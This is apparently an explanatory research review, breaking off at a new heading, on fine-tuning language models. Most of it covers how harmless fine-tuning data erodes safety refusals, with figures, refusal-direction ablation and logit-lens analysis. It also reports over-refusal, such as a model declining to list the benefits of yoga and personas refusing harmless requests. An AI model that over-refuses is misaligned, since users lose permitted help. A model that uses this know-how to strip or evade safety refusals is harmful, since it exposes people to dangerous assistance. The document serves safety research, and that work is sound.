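A model can learn a company's tone from very few examples. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give conversational answers suited to a voice service. Lacking recordings of real calls, they had another model write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles and simplify the answers until they read easily. After training on only 100 of these examples, most versions of the model gave conversational replies more than 90% of the time. The original model consistently failed to do so, although its system prompt asked for that tone. Using more than 1,000 examples brought little further improvement.

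They counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A reply that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 73 and passes, while one that averages 25 words and 1.7 syllables scores 38 and fails. The scale gives higher scores to short words and short sentences, so a rude reply or one in a competitor's house style could easily pass. The experiment is good evidence that a model quickly learns a simple manner of speaking, but a brand voice with its own vocabulary and sense of humour may take more examples. Marquardt and Brule also found that the trained models' answers moved closer in meaning to the expected ones, but their measure compares general meaning and could miss a wrong date.

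A model learns tone quickly, partly because almost every sentence in the training data carries it, while a particular fact may appear only once. Tone also tends to involve tokens that the model initially gives a low probability, and training adjusts the model most strongly on those.

A model can pick up a style of answering that nobody meant to teach it. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, trained four models on questions and answers drawn from BMW's car manuals and fault reports. The reference answers for the manuals averaged only 15 tokens. After training, GPT-4o's answers about the manuals fell from an average of 166 tokens to 26, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 233 to 19. The chemicals firm might welcome shorter replies, but if its closed support tickets rarely include the advice to open a window,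 the model will probably stop giving that advice.

### Teaching a company's facts

The BMW researchers mainly wanted to compare fine-tuning with retrieval as ways to supply company knowledge. Retrieval consistently gave better answers. With retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, also matched GPT-4o on the car manuals.

The fault reports were harder because they are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. Sturm and colleagues estimated the full cost of getting a correct answer, including the time people spend checking replies and redoing failed ones. It reached $1.43 per question for a model without fine-tuning, more than the $1 they assumed it would cost a person to find the answer unaided. Fine-tuned models cost about the same as models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was fairly light, with a single pass over the data for the GPT models. GPT-4o both wrote the questions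 and graded the answers.

A much larger training effort can teach a model a good deal. *Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turned an enterprise's internal documents into 221,294 training questions and answers, and added about 107,000 general examples to preserve the model's other abilities. It tested Qwen3-32B on 707 questions that staff had written separately, with no documents in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the share of acceptable answers, including partly correct ones, from 52.76% to 80.06%. Reinforcement learning on the questions that the model still got wrong then raised it to 91.51%.

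After fine-tuning alone, automatic judges still flagged invented content in 34% of the answers. The average score on three general tests fell from 88.6% to 84.6% after fine-tuning, despite the general examples, and to 83.4% after the reinforcement stage. The test questions came from the same body of knowledge as the training data, so the scores do not show how well the model would handle next year's procedures.

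Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) shows more clearly how training on raw documents can affect an assistant. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then measured how well the model answered questions about them and followed instructions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Internal questions | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
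| Trained on 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mix, followed by distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge of the company but almost halved its score for following instructions. Mixing in general chat examples answered by the original Qwen3-8B, a form of replay, prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of these examples prevented all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its original behaviour.

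The last row comes from on-policy distillation. The fine-tuned model writes replies to general requests, the original model assigns a probability to each token, and further training moves the fine-tuned model's outputs towards the original's. This restored most of the instruction-following without erasing what the model had learned about the company. A firm using this method needs a second round of training and the original model's token probabilities, which are easy to get for an open model.

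*Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) reports that a LoRA adapter trained on 15 documents answered 85.7% of 2,009 questions correctly without access to the documents at test time, compared with 62.6% for an untrained model with keyword retrieval. However, the scoring favoured the adapter's style of answer. The untrained model scored only 67.5% even when given the passage containing the answer, so much of the gap may be due to phrasing.

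*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a different approach, which uses synthetic text generated from a small set of documents to present the same facts in many more ways. Continued pretraining on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%. The 16.73-point gain was close to the 20.86 points that retrieval added to the model without this training, and retrieval still helped after the training.

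Retrieval depends on finding the right passage, which is not easy in a real company's files. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval the standard way to give models information that was missing from their training. Its test collection has about 500,000 synthetic company documents, including misfiled pages, near-duplicates and contradictions. Despite the difficulty of finding the right passage, a firm with ordinary resources should probably use retrieval for its policies and fine-tuning for tone and format, because teaching a model the policies through fine-tuning would take a great many examples.

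### How new facts damage old ones

Ye and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues had already reported this effect with short questions and answers in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found it in longer texts and in ordinary instruction data.

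Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training, counting each wrong answer as a hallucination. During the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the format of the task, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, accuracy fell to 78%. A model trained only on familiar facts stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

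The damage depended on what the new facts were about. After a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random strings of characters, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents them in similar ways. If so, training on the firm's part numbers should do less harm than training on the family's facts about Tom and Sarah, because the model has read about thousands of people with similar names.

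Interference can also affect what the model says on other subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned names became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This effect could also lead the model to mention the beach house in an answer about mortgages.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the loss by adding a second term to the training loss:

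loss = loss on the training text + λ × KL(snapshot, current model)

The snapshot is a frozen copy of the model that has learned the question format but none of the new facts. λ is the weight in the loss on KL divergence from the snapshot's predictions. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on the test facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and other methods that restrict how the weights change gave much worse results.

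Researchers also found a way to teach a model the format without the facts. When they trained only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens, the model learned the task but only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%. This might suit a firm that uses fine-tuning for tone and retrieval for facts. In a test with more realistic instruction data, the method preserved factual accuracy best, but the model's answers were somewhat worse.

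### Whether a habit leaves its subject

An owner usually wants a habit to apply even in conversations that the corpus doesn't cover. De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a deliberately trivial habit would carry over in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it for gift ideas, general facts and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers, so the habit stayed mostly within mathematics.

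They then began every training solution with a sentence saying that the writer always puts the final answer in a box. The mathematics stayed the same, but the model now boxed 94.5% of its answers to other questions, partly because it learned to write the sentence itself and then tended to act on it. But the habit also spread when the sentence did not come first, and it spread just as well when the loss excluded the boxed answers, so that the model never trained directly on producing them.

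In a control experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a neutral sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, still about twice the rate for plain examples. The researchers have no explanation. The model may have learned to open any reply with the filler sentence, which in training had always been followed by a boxed answer, but that would not explain why the rate varied so much between fillers.

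If the chemicals firm wants every reply to end with an emergency number, it should therefore not train only on examples about bleach. It could include other subjects or have the examples state the rule. De la Fuente and Conmy found that stating reasons helped in a similar way when they trained a model to show concern for animals, a trait closer to the opinions and stances that can spread well beyond a corpus.

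A family has less control over this, because nobody in a family chat explains that they always write in lower case. The aunt's style may therefore appear when the prompt resembles a family conversation and disappear when someone asks about a tax form. Marquardt and Brule's results don't rule this out, because their training data and test questions both covered many subjects and had the same format.

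### Long conversations

Even a persona that works at the start of a conversation may not last. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. They ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers asked the models the same test questions at ten points in each dialogue.

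The characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined, and their answers to personality questions became more like those of the same model with no character assigned. The decline was steeper in the practical dialogues, where each request called for the kind of answer an assistant would give. Even the longest dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so a lack of room did not cause the decline.

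Refusals changed along with the characters. At first, the models with a character answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, and refused more harmless ones. As the dialogues went on, they refused harmful requests more often and came to resemble the plain assistant. In the interviews, however, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. A test at the first message could therefore misrepresent how a model will behave at the fiftieth.

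These characters came from prompts, and a fine-tuned voice might last longer because an adapter affects the computation of every token, while a system prompt stays at the start of a growing conversation. But a long session of practical questions looks less and less like a family chat, so a voice that the model associates with family chats could weaken. We can't tell from the experiments on imitation, because the chats in *IMPersona* lasted three minutes and Guo and colleagues compared replies to separate questions. An owner could find out by asking the model the same few questions at the start of a conversation and again after fifty exchanges about something else.

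### Private details in the weights

A model that has learned private facts can repeat them to anyone who asks. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the trained model could answer 94.6% of the questions about the 8,000 facts it had not known. Those facts came from Wikipedia, but the training would work the same way on a list of medical appointments. The figure is for short facts that the model saw repeatedly in question form. It does not measure how often a model recites whole messages word for word, and a model is less likely to learn a detail that appears once in fifteen years of chat. The family has no list of which details the model learned, and if the grandfather's drinking is one of them, a guest who uses the model may find out about it.

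Removing names from the corpus protects privacy less than one might hope. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied written profiles that AI agents use to act on a person's behalf, which they produced from simulated conversations with 50 invented users. When they removed or disguised personal information, the profiles lost mostly surface habits of communication and kept much about the person's background and personality. An owner can read and correct these text files before use, but can't do the same with the weights of a fine-tuned model.

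Much of the text in a private corpus also belongs to other people. The archive behind the Personal Imitation Game contained messages from or to 2,949 people besides the author, and they had not explicitly agreed to its use. Wellyanto and colleagues replaced their names, kept the raw messages on the author's device, and destroyed the processed archive and search index when the study ended. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues went further and left out all messages from people who had not consented.

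Both precautions are harder to apply after fine-tuning. If a cousin later asks the family to remove her messages, deleting them from the archive does not remove what the model learned from them. The family would have to delete the adapter and train a new one without her messages.

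## Why harmless training data weakens refusals

A corpus can weaken a model's refusals even if it contains no harmful requests or answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, and Databricks employees wrote Dolly's. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, with the same system prompt both times. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

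| Model and training data | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Even the worst affected model gave fully harmful answers to less than a third of the requests. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning tended to draw harmful answers more often than the rest. Training on openly harmful examples removed far more refusals than training on either of these datasets did.

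Both models are now obsolete, but the result started a long argument about its cause. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier alignment, or that training a model to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. Their experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### One hundred ordinary examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with far less data. The researchers fine-tuned two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, adjusting all the weights in some runs and using LoRA in others. They measured harmful compliance, as judged by another model, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

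| Model and training | Harmful compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama, all weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama, all weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, before training | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, all weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
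| Qwen, all weights, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers describe the loss of general usefulness as mild compared with the loss of refusals. That is fair for Qwen, which lost about five points on MMLU after 100 examples, but Llama lost almost fourteen. A hundred everyday questions and answers should not reduce a model's general knowledge that much, so the training must have been aggressive. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28% on a test where guessing scores 25%, and no owner would keep a model that performs so poorly.

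The 75% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a family or firm that trains carefully. Critics of this research argue that gentler optimisation avoids much of the loss of refusals. After training on 100 examples with LoRA, which most small owners would use anyway, Llama complied with harmful requests slightly less often than before. An optimiser designed to make the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights helped much less, and Llama still complied with 63.3% of harmful requests.

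LoRA protected Llama's refusals less as the training data grew. After 5,000 examples, the model answered 45% of the harmful requests but had lost only three points on MMLU. An owner who tested only its general ability would probably notice nothing wrong. On Qwen, the same amount of data raised harmful compliance by less than two points, so the choice of starting model can matter as much as the corpus.

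Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained copies of both models on either 256 safety examples or about 10,000 written refusals. After this training, none of the copies answered any of the test requests. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 ordinary examples then raised harmful compliance to 86% and 60% for the two Llama copies, and to 72% and 68% for the Qwen copies. A Llama copy that received its safety training through direct preference optimization rose to 67%. Harmful compliance ended between about 65% and 80% for the released models and their copies when the examples came from Dolly instead of Alpaca.

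After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples answered 24.5% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% for the model Meta released. A perfect score before fine-tuning is evidently a poor predictor of how well the refusals will last.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of the copy trained on 10,000 refusals from 90% to 47%. The released model had refused 45% of those requests before the added safety training, so on this test fine-tuning erased nearly all of the gain from that training without lowering refusals below the released model's rate.

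### The refusal–compliance margin

To see how the balance changes inside a model, Guo, Chen and colleagues listed some tokens that typically open a refusal and others that typically open an answer. They then compared the highest logit in each list at the first token of the reply:

margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit

If the model had to choose between just those two tokens, the margin alone would determine its chance of opening with a refusal:

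chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−margin)

A margin of +3 gives a 95% chance of refusal. If training lowers the margin by 4, to −1, the chance falls to 27%. A model set to always pick the most probable token would go from always refusing that request to never refusing it.

Training can shrink the margin by lowering the refusal logit, or by leaving that logit unchanged and raising the compliance logit above it. The user sees the same thing in both cases, but in the second the model still computes a refusal as strong as before.

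The formula describes a choice between two options, but a real model chooses from its whole vocabulary. This matters especially for the family because the aunt's "lol" would be on neither list.

### Inside the fine-tuned model

A transformer converts its hidden state to logits only after the last layer. The logit lens is a technique that also applies this conversion after each earlier layer, which gives a rough early estimate of the output. Guo, Chen and colleagues used it on the Llama copy with 10,000 extra refusals, before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

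Before fine-tuning, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and finished higher than the compliance logit. Fine-tuning left a refusal signal in place, and the refusal logit still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal logit never exceeded it.

The researchers then tried to transplant the aligned model's behaviour. They gave both models the same harmful request, copied one layer's hidden state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins, and measured how much of the lost margin came back:

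share recovered = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

Suppose the aligned model's margin is +3 and the fine-tuned model's is −1. If copying a state from the aligned model raises the fine-tuned model's margin to +2, it has recovered three of the four lost points, or 75%. In the experiment, copying the final layer's state recovered 97%. Copying in the other direction turned the aligned model's margin negative.

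Guo, Chen and colleagues conclude that the final layer controls the switch from refusing to complying. The 97% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the final layer's state already includes the results of every earlier layer and only has to be converted to logits. Copying it is nearly the same as copying the aligned model's answer. Copying an earlier layer's state recovered less, which is a more useful finding and fits a change late in the network. But the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's own processing of the request, so the experiment can't show exactly where the damage is.

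They also used Fisher curvature to measure how sensitive the refusals are to small changes in the weights. A small step of size α in a direction with curvature λ changes the model's output probabilities by about ½λα², measured as KL divergence. After fine-tuning, the highest curvature in one part of the final layer rose to 11.2 times its earlier value for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions in a control experiment. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary training makes a narrow pathway to refusal fragile.

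The higher curvature may have a simpler explanation. The calculation uses the gradient on a fixed refusal text, and that gradient grows whenever the text becomes less probable, just as the gradient on "lol" is large when the model gives it a low probability. A model that has stopped refusing for any reason would therefore tend to show higher curvature. The paper's explanation also fits poorly with the aligned model's low curvature before fine-tuning, which would suggest that its refusals were hard to disturb. The logit lens gives better support for the idea that compliance outweighs refusal, though only in one model that had learned many uniformly worded refusals.

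### Repair with ten examples

After models were fine-tuned on 100 ordinary examples, further training on just 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen families. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model to recognise hundreds of different harmful requests from scratch, so the models had probably kept most of that ability. Similarly, a little further training restored the reasoning skills lost in the off-model training described earlier.

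However, training on ten refusals might teach a model to refuse more requests of every kind. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which do not measure over-refusal. Most scores barely changed, but one Llama copy fell from 66% to 56% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

The researchers also found that making the model begin its reply with a fixed apology reduced its compliance with harmful requests, without further training. Compliance fell from 86% to 35% in the Llama copy trained with 256 extra safety examples, and from 60% to 2% in the copy trained with 10,000 extra refusals. They argue that an apology adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept the knowledge it already had.

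An earlier experiment undercuts that argument. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. Its harmful compliance fell from 69% to 14% when its reply began with "I apologize". Any model trained on enough human writing can finish a refusal once one has started, so recovery after an apology doesn't show how much of the developer's alignment is left.

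### What the rival explanations predict

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the loss of refusals. They overlap, but each implies a different experimental result.

| Proposed cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply | Most damage comes early in training, from data that changes how replies begin |
| Refusal depends on a single internal direction | Refusals on every subject weaken together |
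| Some new examples pull the weights against the safety training | Refusals survive if the corpus has no such examples |
| The new data resembles the developer's safety data | Refusals survive training on dissimilar data |
| The model forgets in general | Refusals and other abilities decline together |

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then compared its token probabilities with the pretrained model's over the course of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that, so an aligned model that has begun a harmful answer will often continue it.

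Ordinary alignment training encourages this. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because people don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom goes on to produce harmful text, so raters have little of it to penalise.

They also fine-tuned such a model on two harmless datasets. The first, SAMSum, consists of messenger-style conversations with summaries. It is about as close as these public datasets come to a family's archive, although the model learns to write the summaries, not the messages. The second trains a model to turn questions into database queries.

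Llama's harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten training steps on the conversations, and to 25.5% after more than 600. With the database queries, it reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% by the end. Most of the increase came in those first ten steps, when the gradients on the first few tokens of each reply were unusually large. The aligned model gave high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when a request was harmless, but the new examples went straight to the answer. The researchers suggest that the large corrections at those positions also disrupt the openings of refusals.

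To test this, they added a penalty for changing the first five tokens. With the penalty, harmful compliance was 3.2% on both datasets, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% for ordinary training in the same series of runs, and the model learned the tasks almost as well. But they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps in those runs. In a control experiment with the gradual increase but no penalty, harmful compliance was nearly as low, at 3.8% and 3.3%. With the penalty but no gradual increase, it was 2.0% for the database queries and 23.1% for the conversations.

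The control fits the finding that the damage comes early, but it doesn't establish that the first tokens cause the damage, because a gentler start protects every token. The loss is also not inevitable. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B went only from 1.8% to 2.0% after ordinary training on the conversations, though its learning rate was lower.

Better evidence for this account comes from experiments that change the alignment training. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama on synthetic examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model lost fewer refusals when they later fine-tuned it on ordinary data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting preference examples in planned stages also deepens alignment, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply rising from 3.3 to 9.0. Developers could apparently make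 refusals reach deeper into a reply, so the weakness comes from current training methods and may not affect every future model.

### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction in the hidden state that largely controlled whether the model refused. When this direction was removed, the models answered most harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

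If refusal depends on something so narrow, a small accidental change could affect it on every subject at once. Some of the curvature measurements by Guo, Chen and colleagues also suggest that refusal is narrow. In the original Llama model, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Neither result shows that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals in this way.

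Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or needs more information. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core, with extra features that shape the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other research that found families of directions that can produce refusals.

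Refusals of different kinds of request can share a core and still weaken unevenly, as they did in the losses that Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured in 2023. Suppose a model's refusal margin, in log-odds, is +5 for a request about explosives and +1 for a misleading campaign leaflet. If a single change inside the model lowers both margins by 2, the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 95% for the explosives and from 73% to 27% for the leaflet.

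By the same arithmetic, if over-refusals have smaller margins than refusals of plainly dangerous requests, moderate training should remove the over-refusals first. The chemicals firm would then get roughly what it wanted, provided it stopped training in time.

### Conflicting gradients and similar data

A training example conflicts with a refusal when the weight changes that make the example's answer more probable also make the refusal less probable. Some researchers have argued that a minority of the examples in a harmless dataset conflict in this way and cause most of the weakening of refusals. If so, a corpus without them should be safe to train on.

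Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this by training the released Llama model and its two copies on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training. When they measured conflict one way, harmful compliance was between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. When they measured it another way, harmful compliance was between 62% and 71%, and for one of the three models the low-conflict examples did more harm than the random ones. Conflict affects how much refusals weaken, but they weaken a great deal even when there is little conflict. These runs adjusted all the weights and were as harsh as the earlier ones, so they don't show whether low-conflict data would be safe under gentler training.

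In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) look instead at how closely the new data resembles the data from which the model learned its refusals. They suggest that training on similar material disturbs refusals more easily when the model learned them from a narrow range of examples. Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own assistants from pretrained Llama 2 models. Each learned to refuse from 5,000 safety examples that were especially similar to a later task, especially dissimilar to it, or chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned each assistant on that task.

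| Model and later task | Harmful compliance, similar safety data | Random | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Dissimilar safety data gave the best result in each row, by at most 10.3 points. Before fine-tuning on the later task, the 7B assistants answered only about 7% of harmful requests, and the 13B assistants answered between 10% and 17% on average. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in every version by far more than similarity can explain. The 13B assistants with similar safety data already answered more harmful requests before fine-tuning, which accounts for part of the gap between the 13B versions.

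The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the later training data, and so did mixing refusals into that later data. When Hsiung and colleagues used all of their roughly 7,700 safety examples, the 13B model's figure after SAMSum was 53.3%. A family's messages probably look very little like a developer's safety data, but on these results the difference offers only slight protection.

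### General forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at many things the corpus doesn't cover, and refusing could be just one of them. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama and Qwen on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 Alpaca examples. After the Alpaca training, accuracy on SciQ fell from 91% to 77% for Llama and from 96% to 91% for Qwen. SciQ is a fairer comparison with recently trained refusals than MMLU is, because the models' SciQ skills were also recently trained.

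General forgetting explains the weakening of refusals poorly, though, because refusals and general knowledge did not decline together. When the researchers adjusted all of Llama's weights, harmful compliance had already reached 75% after 100 examples and was slightly lower after 5,000, while MMLU scores kept falling, from 55% to 28%. With LoRA, harmful compliance rose by 39 points while MMLU scores fell by only three.

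Very high compliance can be hard to maintain in a badly damaged model, because a harmful answer counts only if it is good enough for the judge to rate it harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why longer training did not keep raising harmful compliance.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) also rejects forgetting as a full explanation, after finding that the internal structure behind refusals had moved during fine-tuning. However, that experiment used harmful training examples, which push directly against refusals, so ordinary data may not move the structure in the same way. Another proposal, elasticity, goes further than forgetting in claiming that a model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour.

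### Recognising harm without refusing

To decline a dangerous request, a model has to recognise the danger, and that recognition has to lead to a refusal. Research summarised in *Minionese* found separate directions for recognition and refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *DataShield* (2026) applies this distinction to harmless training data and hypothesises that such data mainly makes the model more compliant.

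Models that accept speech allow a partial test because developers usually fine-tune them without changing the encoder, which converts sound into a form the language model can use. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) trained three such models on harmless spoken questions, using LoRA on the language model only. The encoder's output for a given recording stayed the same, so any loss of refusals had to come from the language model.

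Fine-tuning on randomly chosen data had modest and uneven effects. Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 7.7% of 520 harmful spoken requests before fine-tuning and between 14% and 25% afterward, depending on the amount of training data. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 0.2% to between 5% and 12%. Kimi-Audio started at 4.6% and ended at 5.4%, 2.9% or 32.7%. The study's highest figure, 87%, came from specially selected examples, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary corpus would do.

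Roh and his co-authors measured the refusal signal in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni after training on selected data. The signal normally rises sharply in the late layers. After training on speech, its strength in one late layer fell from about 186 to as little as 8 in Audio Flamingo 3, and from about 310 to 37 in one version of Qwen2.5-Omni. The Qwen figures may be unreliable because the researchers defined the signal by comparing refused requests with answered ones, and the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests.

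Reasoning scores changed little by comparison. Roh and colleagues tested one fine-tuned version of each model. The score fell by 5.3 points for Kimi-Audio and 4.0 for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that the models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them.

The frozen encoder alone doesn't prove this. It preserves the sound of a request, but recognising that the request is dangerous presumably happens at least partly in the language model, which the training did change. A second experiment gives stronger support. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the same three versions to refuse harmful requests, compliance with those requests fell from 66%, 24% and 30% to below 1% in all three. A model that could no longer recognise harmful requests could not have done this unless it had started refusing nearly everything. Ruling that out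 would require testing harmless requests under the same prompt.

Roh and colleagues believe that fine-tuning damages recognition and refusal together in text models, unlike in audio models. But Guo, Chen and colleagues' text models could be repaired quickly and kept a refusal signal, which suggests otherwise. Text and audio models may be more alike than Roh and colleagues think.

The subject of the training data also doesn't easily explain the differences between training on speech and training on text. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on a selected set of spoken questions raised harmful compliance to 20%, but training it on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful compliance was higher after training on the transcripts (16%) than on the speech (9%). An owner who finds nothing objectionable in a corpus has learned little about how it will affect the model's refusals.

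### What the evidence favours

The most likely explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning makes direct answers more likely at the start of a reply, until they outweigh a refusal that the model still partly computes. This fits the early damage, the rising refusal logit in a model that no longer refuses, and the repair with ten examples. Conflicting and similar data can weaken refusals further, and general forgetting probably adds to the effect when training is long or harsh. The role of the first tokens most needs further testing, because a gradual start to training protected refusals almost as well as a penalty aimed at those tokens.

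The firm's support tickets fit this explanation closely. Their replies go straight to the fix, so training on them would push the model towards answering directly at the point where it would otherwise refuse.

The effect of the family's messages is harder to predict. A reply that starts with "lol" could still become a refusal or an answer, so the model would have to choose between them at the second or third token, where the developer's safety training may have less influence. But the aunt has surely written "no" and "don't be daft" many times in fifteen years. A model trained on her messages might refuse a dangerous request in her words, or it might joke about it. None of these experiments trained a model to write messages like hers.

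If the model still recognises dangerous requests, the family could first try stating in the system prompt what the model should decline, which is easier than training it further. The results from the audio models are encouraging, but the family would need to test the prompt with both dangerous requests and the frank questions it wants answered.

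## What decides how many refusals remain

The same harmless data can leave a model's refusals almost intact or remove most of them. When Guo, Chen and colleagues trained one Llama model on 100 everyday examples, it answered 75% of harmful requests if they trained all its weights, but only 2% if they used LoRA. The outcome depends on how much training changes the model, what the corpus looks like, whether it includes any refusals, and which model the owner starts from.

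### How far training moves the model

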